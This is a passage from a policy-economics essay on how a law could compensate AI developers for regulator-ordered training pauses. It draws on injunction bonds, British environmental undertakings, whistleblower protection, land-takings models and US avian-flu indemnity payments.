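The memorandum left judges' powers unchanged. National Law Review's *Two New Procedural Wrinkles That May Disincentivize Challenges to Federal Policies* pointed out that judges still decide the bond amount, and that many were already setting it at zero. In January 2026, Robinson concluded that courts had denied bonds in most cases against the government. But Robinson's main examples mostly predate the memorandum, so they are better evidence of what judges were already doing than of how they responded to it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court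 limited injunctions against the government in a different way, ruling that federal judges probably cannot extend them to people who are not plaintiffs.

A pause request against a private developer would be more like the refinery case than these challenges to the government. Robinson accepts that bonds make sense in commercial disputes, where a company can suffer measurable losses. The refinery's owner was also a company, but the court accepted a bond far below the company's costs because the residents were poor and needed clean water.

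### Undertakings in British environmental cases

In the 1990s the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds challenged the British government's decision to leave Lappel Bank, mudflats in Kent, out of a protected zone so that a port could expand. In 1995 the House of Lords referred the case to the European Court of Justice but refused to protect the site in the meantime, because the charity would not give an undertaking in damages, a promise to cover the losses from delay. The European court ruled in the charity's favour in 1996, but by then the port had built over the mudflats.

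The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, requires that legal challenges not be "prohibitively expensive". The European Commission argued that Britain was breaking this rule, partly because of undertakings in damages. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2014), the CJEU agreed that the rule covers the financial conditions of a temporary order as well as legal fees, and found that British law did not adequately guarantee compliance with it.

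England had already changed its court rules in 2013. If a case under the convention requires an injunction to prevent significant environmental damage, the judge must pay particular attention to whether an undertaking would make the case prohibitively expensive for the applicant. The judge must also make sure the court hears the case promptly.

That combination would work well for training pauses. If a requester can pay very little, the cheapest way to protect the developer is to shorten the review. Finishing in 15 days instead of 45 would cut the developer's loss by two-thirds without asking the requester for anything.

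### Strict security or waiver

The best argument for strict security is that the developer may have no other way to recover its loss, as in American federal courts. A required payment also helps a judge who has only a few hours to decide, because it tests how confident the requester is in its own evidence. The White House's complaint about fundraising could apply to some requesters. A charity that raised $2 million from the publicity around any pause would be like the rival on a smaller scale, and its payment should be about $2 million higher. According to Robinson, Bray has suggested that wider use of bonds could reduce the abuse of injunctions.

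The argument for waiving the bond is that a charity asks for a pause mostly on other people's behalf, and requiring full security would keep its evidence from being heard, however good it is. Judges can still refuse a request after waiving the bond. *Preliminary Injunctions and Environmental Litigation* cites a 2017 study in which plaintiffs won about 29% of their requests for preliminary injunctions in environmental cases. Judges evidently refuse many requests without relying on large bonds to deter applicants, although the figure does not show whether they refused the right ones.

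Much of the disagreement arises because a bond has to both compensate the developer and discourage weak requests. If a fund covered most of the developer's loss, waiving the bond would no longer leave the developer unpaid, and the requester's payment would only have to discourage weak requests. That payment could be modest for everyone except the developer's rivals.

### Other ways to discourage bad requests

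A filing fee is the simplest alternative. If the requester gets it back when the review confirms the danger, the fee works exactly like s in the model, and the regulator holds the money from the start. On the assumed figures, a charity with a $10 million benefit would deposit $100,000. A non-refundable fee is worse because requesters pay the same amount whether they were right or wrong.

Cost awards would make the losing side pay for the winner's lawyers and experts. They rise with the length of the dispute, so a rich developer could deter a charity by running up its own legal bill. In Aarhus Convention cases, English courts normally cap what a losing claimant must pay at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation, and a pause law could set similar caps.

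The rule must also define who won. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), as National Law Review explains, the Supreme Court held that civil-rights plaintiffs who win only a preliminary injunction cannot recover their legal fees, even if the government then gives them what they wanted. The plaintiffs put the cost of the federal appeals at $800,000. Under a similar rule, a developer could fix a dangerous model during the pause, end the case, and leave the requester to pay its own legal fees. If the reviewers find that the original checkpoint was dangerous, the requester should recover its costs, even if the developer has since fixed the model.

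Suspending the right to request a pause, as the test-ban treaty permits after abusive inspection requests, would affect even organisations with too little money to be deterred by a fine. But the law should suspend requesters for misconduct, not for being wrong. If an honest organisation requested a pause only when it saw a 10% chance of danger, there would be a 73% chance that its first three requests all proved unfounded. A rule that banned requesters after three unfounded pauses would therefore remove most of the careful ones. It would do little to stop a rival, which could set up a new organisation and keep making requests.

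Fines for false evidence are better targeted, but they have to be large because lies are hard to detect. If a rival gained $50 million from a pause and had a 25% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. Even a fine that large would not deter a rival that exaggerated the importance of true but weak evidence. So rivals that request a pause should have to pay whenever it proves unfounded, even without proof that they lied.

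Making requesters liable only for bad faith would set s at zero for every honest requester. The law would then depend on the regulator to reject weak requests. That could work for charities if the regulator had enough staff to check the evidence quickly. Otherwise, a small refundable fee would be a sensible addition, because even an honest organisation can be careless when a mistake costs it nothing.

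### Why informants need separate rules

The safety organisation and the regulator could both check the engineer's test results before acting on them, so there is little reason to make the engineer pay if the results proved misleading.

The model supports the same conclusion. If avoiding a catastrophe were worth $100,000 to the engineer, the right payment would be $1,000, but an engineer who speaks up already risks losing a job worth far more than that. The law should therefore charge informants nothing and protect them from retaliation, or too few will come forward.

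California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides some of that protection. A frontier developer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but does not have to be right. This covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

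SB 53 would probably not have protected the engineer in the running example, because a private safety organisation is not on that list. The law also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pause law should protect anyone, including contractors and outside researchers, who honestly gives evidence to the regulator, whether directly or through an organisation entitled to request pauses. It should also bar the developer from suing an honest informant for the cost of the pause.

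Banks already have this kind of protection. In the United States, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities is not liable to the customer, although courts have disagreed about whether the report must be in good faith. Britain protects good-faith reports by statute. Before that statute, two customers sued HSBC's private bank for more than $300 million for delaying their payments while it reported suspected money laundering. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2012 after finding that the bank's suspicion was genuine. Few banks would report a doubtful transfer if an honest mistake could make them liable for that much.

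Governments could also pay informants. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) considers rewards for people who expose serious money laundering, funded by fines and recovered assets. If evidence of a real danger earned $5 million, an engineer who saw a 10% chance that a danger was real could expect $500,000 on average, which might make up for the risk to their career. The reward would also attract weaker reports, since even a 1% chance would be worth $50,000.

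Rivals would try to use these protections. A rival could give its evidence to a charity, pay the charity to make the request, and claim to be only an informant. The law should treat anyone who funds or directs a request as a requester. It also should not protect an informant who forges evidence.

### When penalties for silence produce too many reports

Some people have a legal duty to raise the alarm, and punishing them for silence can lead them to raise too many alarms. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, studied US banks, which must report suspicious transactions. The government fines a bank if it fails to report a transaction that later proves to be money laundering, but not if it reports an innocent one. In the years before the paper, Riggs Bank paid $25 million and AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to report.

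In Takáts's model, a bank sees an imperfect signal about each transaction and can tell the government only whether the transaction is suspicious. If the fine for failing to report is moderate, the bank reports the transactions that look bad. If the fine is too high, the bank reports everything to protect itself, and the government learns nothing about which transactions to investigate.

The effect would be similar with AI. Suppose auditors review 1,000 unusual test results, of which ten point to a real danger, and their judgement is correct 90% of the time. If they report only the results that worry them, they send the regulator nine dangerous cases and 99 harmless ones. If the regulator had time to investigate 100 of these reports, it would find about eight of the dangers. If the auditors reported all 1,000 results, the regulator would find only one on average.

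Takáts recommends lower fines for failing to report, possibly combined with a fee for each report so that banks bear some of the cost of wasting investigators' time. As evidence, he notes that American fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions had fallen. He also finds that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more thoroughly and is already more likely to catch a bank that stays silent.

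Later evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after official inspections. Inspected banks then filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure to report can therefore produce useful information, at least when it comes from inspectors who examine how a bank works and not only from the threat of a fine.

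The FRONTIER Act's auditors could face the problem Takáts describes, because a cautious auditor could refer anything unusual for fear of losing its licence over an unreported risk. But the regulator is less likely to be swamped than in banking, because there are far fewer frontier runs than bank transfers. An auditor can also send the test results and an estimate of the risk's probability, whereas the banks in the model can only say that a transaction is suspicious.

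A pause law should require auditors to estimate the probability that each warning is correct, and the regulator should use those estimates to judge auditors over time. If an auditor assigns a 10% probability to a set of warnings and about one in ten proves correct, the auditor is doing the job well, even though the rest prove unfounded. The regulator would need patience, because even an auditor whose 10% estimates were perfectly accurate would have a 35% chance of seeing none of its first ten warnings confirmed.

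## Moral hazard among developers and regulators

Compensation can make a developer less careful, because someone else then bears the cost of an unfounded pause. A developer that expects full compensation may start a risky run sooner, put off testing for dangerous capabilities, or give the regulator too little information to resolve its doubts quickly. Once paused, it may have little reason to resume quickly. Whether regulators order too many pauses or too few also depends partly on whose budget the compensation comes from.

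### How large the retained share must be

Suppose the developer in the running example could cut the chance of an unfounded pause from 30% to 10% by spending $20 million on earlier testing. With $600 million at stake, the testing would save an expected $120 million, six times its cost.

A developer that received no compensation would pay for the tests. A fully compensated developer would save nothing by testing and would be $20 million worse off. If the developer keeps a share r of the loss, it will test when

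**r × $120 million > $20 million**

so r must be more than one sixth, which is $100 million of a $600 million loss.

A retained share of 20% is just enough to make the developer pay for the tests, because it saves an expected $24 million by spending $20 million. At that share, the developer would not spend $50 million on tests with the same effect, although they would still be well worth the money. If the $20 million tests cut the chance of a pause only from 30% to 25%, they would save $30 million in total, and the developer would pay for them only if it retained more than two-thirds of the loss. A modest retained share encourages cheap precautions but not all the expensive ones that are worthwhile.

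When legislators set the share of losses a developer must bear, they should include any losses the law already leaves uncompensated. If the law excludes $180 million of delayed profit from a total loss of $600 million, the developer already bears 30%. Deducting a further 20% from the remaining $420 million would raise its share to 44%.

Overpayment can leave a developer with little reason to answer the reviewers' questions promptly. Under the fixed rate of $10 million a day, a developer that had redeployed its whole cluster and had no delayed profit would gain about $6.6 million from each extra day of the pause.

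### The economics of taking land

Economists have studied a similar problem with land that the government may take for public use. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) found that if the government's decision to take land does not depend on how owners use it, paying them nothing is efficient, unlike paying them in full.

Suppose an owner can spend $100,000 on a building that would add $130,000 to the value of a plot, but there is a 30% chance that the state will take the plot and demolish the building. The building is worth $91,000 on average, less than it costs, so the owner should not build. But with full compensation, the owner receives $130,000 whether or not the state takes the land, and therefore builds, which loses society $9,000 on average.

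Miceli and Segerson (2011) explain in *Regulatory Takings*, a review of the research, that any fixed payment is efficient in this model, not only zero, because owners gain nothing from overbuilding if the payment does not rise with the value of the building. A standard price per chip-hour would only partly meet this condition. It would not reward a developer for an optimistic profit forecast, but the payment would still rise with the number of chips the developer put at risk.

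Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, concluded instead that the compensation rule doesn't affect how much owners invest, because owners also pay the taxes that fund compensation. If every plot has a 30% chance of being taken, full compensation requires a tax of 30% of property values. The new building would add $39,000 to its owner's tax bill, leaving $91,000, and the owner would again decide not to build. Levies on computing could restrain AI developers in the same way, but only if they all faced the same risk of a pause. A developer whose training runs were unusually alarming would pay the standard levy but collect more than its share of the compensation.

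A government has what economists call "fiscal illusion" if it counts only the costs in its own budget, which leads it to take too much when it doesn't have to pay compensation. Miceli and Segerson (1994) proposed in *Regulatory Takings* that the government should pay in full for an inefficient restriction, one that costs the owner more than it benefits the public, and pay nothing for an efficient one.

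Under this rule, the government would owe nothing for a pause that cost $600 million and avoided $6 billion of expected harm, but it would owe the full $600 million if the pause avoided only $100 million of expected harm. A government that watched its budget would therefore not order the second pause. Developers would expect only worthwhile pauses, without compensation, and would plan their investments accordingly. If everyone behaved as the model predicts, the government would never have to pay. This is an economic argument for the reasonableness test.

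Several assumptions behind these results fit AI badly. The rule for inefficient restrictions requires courts to measure the benefit of a pause, but experts may disagree about whether the harm at stake was $1 billion or $60 billion. If courts wrongly ruled one in five worthwhile pauses inefficient, the regulator would pay an average of $120 million for each worthwhile pause it ordered.

The argument for paying nothing assumes that landowners cannot influence the government's decision to take their land. AI developers can influence a decision to pause training through their tests, their safeguards and their choice of what to train. Blume and colleagues found that neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient when owners have such influence. Miceli and Segerson explain that an owner who expects to be underpaid may overbuild to make the land too expensive to take. An AI developer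 might similarly commit more chips to a training run to make the regulator hesitate to pause it.

The basic models also assume that the owner's investment is harmless, whereas a larger training run may be more dangerous. A rule proposed by the economist Robert Innes, and described in the review, fits AI better. It applies to owners whose choices affect the public value of their land, for instance as a habitat for an endangered species, and compensates them only if they made those choices efficiently. The equivalent for AI would be to pay only developers that had taken sensible precautions.

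### When refusing to pay backfires

A landowner who fears an uncompensated ban can build before it takes effect. Miceli and Segerson cite a 2003 study by Lueck and Michael, which found that owners were more likely to harvest timber early if it stood near colonies of the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker. The rules meant to protect the bird may therefore have led owners to destroy some of its habitat.

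A developer could behave similarly before a pause law took effect. Suppose it could earn $900 million by starting a training run now or $1 billion by waiting for better safeguards, but waiting carried a 30% chance of an unfounded pause that would cost it $600 million. Without compensation, waiting would be worth $820 million on average, so the developer would start now. If the law covered 80% of the loss, the average value of waiting would rise to $964 million, and the developer would wait.

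Payment can also encourage disclosure. Miceli and Segerson note that landowners who won't be compensated have no incentive to help regulators learn what their land is worth to the public. A developer with an alarming test result has even more to lose by sharing it.

Suppose that reporting the result always leads to a pause that costs the developer $600 million before compensation, that the danger is real in one case in ten, and that the law compensates only unfounded pauses. If the developer's retained share of the loss from an unfounded pause is 20%, reporting costs it $120 million in nine cases out of ten and $600 million in the tenth, or $168 million on average. If a developer that hides the result has a 25% chance of being caught, and the regulator then pauses the run without compensation, hiding the result costs $150 million on average, before any fine.

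The fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion to make reporting cheaper for an uncompensated developer, but only $72 million for one with a 20% retained share. The calculation leaves out the developer's wish to avoid a catastrophe, which also favours reporting, but it still shows why the retained share should not be too high.

### Payments for culled poultry

Governments have long paid farmers for animals they must kill to stop a disease, as the United States has done in the avian influenza outbreak that began in poultry in February 2022. *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (Antognoli, 2026) reports that the outbreak had affected 212 million birds and 1,005 commercial flocks by April 2026. Farmers must cull an infected flock, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, pays them for the birds. The Congressional Research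 Service's *The Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) Outbreak in Poultry, 2022-Present* (2025) reports that APHIS committed $1.811 billion to its response in the first three years, including $1.195 billion for these payments.

The USDA told the Star Tribune that the payments are meant to encourage prompt reporting and private spending on biosecurity, the precautions that keep disease off a farm. The payment formula should encourage prompt reporting. According to Investigate Midwest (2024), the USDA multiplies a standard value by the number of live birds or eggs. The virus kills nearly every bird it infects, so a farmer who delays can claim for fewer birds. A pause law could copy this by deducting a day's compensation for each day that a developer held back an alarming result. A five-day delay would cost the developer about $67 million.

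The payments seem to have done less for biosecurity. In the previous outbreak, in 2014 and 2015, APHIS at first paid farms in full even if they had no biosecurity plan. From 2016 larger farms had to state that they had a plan and were following it, and from 2018 state officials had to audit the paperwork at least every two years. The campaign group Farm Forward reports in *Bird Flu Brief 1.2* (2025) that no farm failed an audit in three years.

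By November 2024, avian influenza had infected 67 commercial farms at least twice, and 19 of those three or more times, according to APHIS's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), a rule that set new conditions for payment. The rule puts payments to these farms at about $227 million, but an announcement by APHIS (2024) a day earlier put them at more than $365 million, or about a third of all such payments. In the rule, APHIS acknowledged the risk that producers would neglect biosecurity because they expected the agency to cover their losses anyway.

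Under the rule, a previously infected farm normally has to pass an in-person inspection before restocking to be eligible for future payments. It must then pass a video inspection every six months until its state is free of the disease. Uninfected farms in the buffer zone around an outbreak must pass an inspection before bringing in new birds. Farmers who move birds into the infected zone get no payment if the birds become infected within 14 days of officials lifting the local controls. A farm also loses eligibility if it does not correct the faults an inspector finds.

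In support of these conditions, APHIS reported that none of the previously infected farms that had volunteered for an audit were infected again within 180 days, though farmers who volunteer may be more careful to begin with. But APHIS's later *Status and Epidemiologic Analyses of HPAI-affected Poultry Flocks* (2026) attributes 51.2% of detections in 2025, the first year of the new rule, to a shared source or spread between farms, up from 43.3% in 2024 and 15.5% in 2022. More than half of those 2025 cases were in Indiana and Ohio, so local clusters may explain the rise better than any failure of the inspections.

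Some infections were probably beyond farmers' control. Zimmerman (2025), a turkey farmer, told a Senate committee that the virus had reached even farms with the strictest precautions. APHIS traces about two-thirds of detections in the outbreak to wildlife, so a farm may be infected repeatedly because it is near a wetland. Farmers also bear part of the loss, since replacement hens may take up to 20 weeks to start laying.

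None of these figures compares farms that expected payment with similar farms that did not, so they cannot measure how much carelessness the payments caused. They show, however, that an agency can spend more than $1 billion on compensation before it starts checking whether recipients take the precautions they promised in writing.

### The regulator's budget

The takings models suggest that a regulator's decisions depend on who pays. Suppose an agency with a $300 million annual budget is considering two pauses, each of which would cost the developer $600 million and is based on a 10% chance of danger. The first could prevent $60 billion of harm, or $6 billion on average, so it is clearly worthwhile. The second could prevent $1 billion, or $100 million on average, which is less than it would cost. The table shows what the agency would do if it cared about preventing harm but counted only the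 costs to its own budget.

| Who bears the loss | Agency's expected bill per pause | Likely decision | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Orders both | $500 million from the second pause |
| Agency | $540 million | Orders neither | $5.4 billion from missing the first pause |
| Fund or treasury | None | Orders both | $500 million from the second pause |

In this example, paying compensation from the agency's own budget leads to by far the worst mistake. Real officials also have other motives. They might fear blame for a catastrophe more than complaints about a delay, which would lead them to order more pauses, while industry pressure would lead them to order fewer. Staffing also affects these decisions, as it did when British councils decided whether to issue stop notices.

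The first and last arrangements look identical to the agency, but they affect developers differently. An uncompensated developer has a strong reason to challenge a poorly justified pause in court or complain to politicians, while one that expects to recover most of its loss may not bother. A fund can therefore remove one of the checks on a careless regulator.

The best remedy is for a fund or the treasury to pay compensation from an account that the agency cannot use for anything else. The agency then neither loses money by ordering a pause nor gains any by refusing one. It should still have to estimate the cost of each pause and publish its reasons. An outside auditor could then compare the agency's estimates of danger with the results of the reviews.

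Charging the agency a small part of the compensation would make it consider cost more carefully. At 1%, an unfounded pause would cost it $6 million, or 2% of its annual budget. But even a small charge would discourage some worthwhile pauses, so it should apply only to delays the agency could have avoided. In the example, ten avoidable days would cost the agency about $1.3 million.

Separate budgets for the agency and the fund can lead the agency to spend too little on reviewers. If spending $3 million on extra reviewers would shorten a pause by ten days, it would save about $133 million, but none of that saving would go to the agency. The fund should therefore be allowed to pay for faster reviews.

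### Conditions, fault and the duty to limit loss

Making developers bear part of the loss encourages care even when the regulator does not know which precautions they should take. If the regulator can identify those precautions, it can make them a condition of payment. For example, if only developers that had completed the $20 million tests could claim compensation, even a developer entitled to full payment would run them, because skipping them would leave it with a 30% chance of an uncompensated $600 million loss, or $180 million on average.

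The poultry audits suggest that regulators should check what developers do as well as what they write down. A pause law could require agreed tests at set stages of training, let inspectors watch some of them, and give developers 72 hours to report alarming results. If a developer filed one log late, the law should deduct from its compensation only the loss the breach caused, as the British planning rule on co-operation does. A developer should still lose all compensation for deliberate concealment.

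Reducing payment when the developer was at fault covers carelessness that the conditions for payment do not cover. However, the parties then have to argue about what a careful developer would have done, which can be expensive when the technology is new. After the pause order, the developer also has a duty to limit its losses by redeploying its chips and helping the reviewers. A simple way to enforce this duty would be to stop the daily payments whenever the developer missed a deadline for answering a question.

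The retained share could be larger than 20%. For some flocks, US poultry regulations (eCFR) authorise payment of only 25% of eligible costs, leaving the owner with 75%. A 75% share would make the AI developer willing to spend up to $90 million on the tests. But on the earlier assumptions, the fine needed to make it report an alarming result would rise from $72 million to about $1.3 billion. The share should be smaller, or zero, for a developer paused solely because of another company's model, since it could have done little to prevent the pause.

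The fund could instead pay for some of the precautions. The USDA covers up to 75% of the cost of fixing the most serious biosecurity problems that its assessors find, according to APHIS. If a pause fund paid 75% of the $50 million cost of the tests, the developer would pay $12.5 million and save $24 million, so it would now run them. The fund would spend $37.5 million and save an expected $96 million in compensation. It should pay only for tests that developers would not otherwise run, though those may be hard to identify.

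### Public money for rich companies

Large companies received much of the poultry money. Public News Service (2025) found that $301 million of it went to the top four producers, although the records it used show what the government owed, not necessarily what it paid. Investigate Midwest found that ten companies received half of all payments between the start of 2023 and September 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As egg prices soared at the supermarket, so did producer profits* (2025) reported that big egg companies received hundreds of millions of dollars in relief while the largest earned record profits.

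The same objection would apply more strongly to compensating AI developers, because some of them are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Miceli and Segerson explain that one argument for compensating landowners is that they often cannot insure themselves against a taking. A company worth that much can bear the loss itself. Miceli and Segerson also point out that raising taxes to pay compensation distorts the economy, so the public would lose more than the developer received.

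The best argument for compensating rich companies is that they have alarming test results too, and refusing to pay them would make those results harder to obtain. A company's wealth also does not make it responsible for another company's false alarm. These are good reasons to pay rich developers something, but they do not require taxpayers to cover their whole loss.

The law could also set a higher retained share for the largest companies. Raising it from 20% to 40% would save $120 million on each unfounded pause, but the fine needed to secure disclosure would rise from $72 million to $504 million. That may be acceptable if these companies can afford the fine and the regulator is willing to impose it.

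Any profit the developer makes because of the pause should reduce its compensation. Egg producers could charge more because the cull had made eggs scarce. A developer that paused alone would be more likely to lose customers, but if a regulator paused the whole industry, the delay to new models might let every developer keep charging high prices for existing ones.
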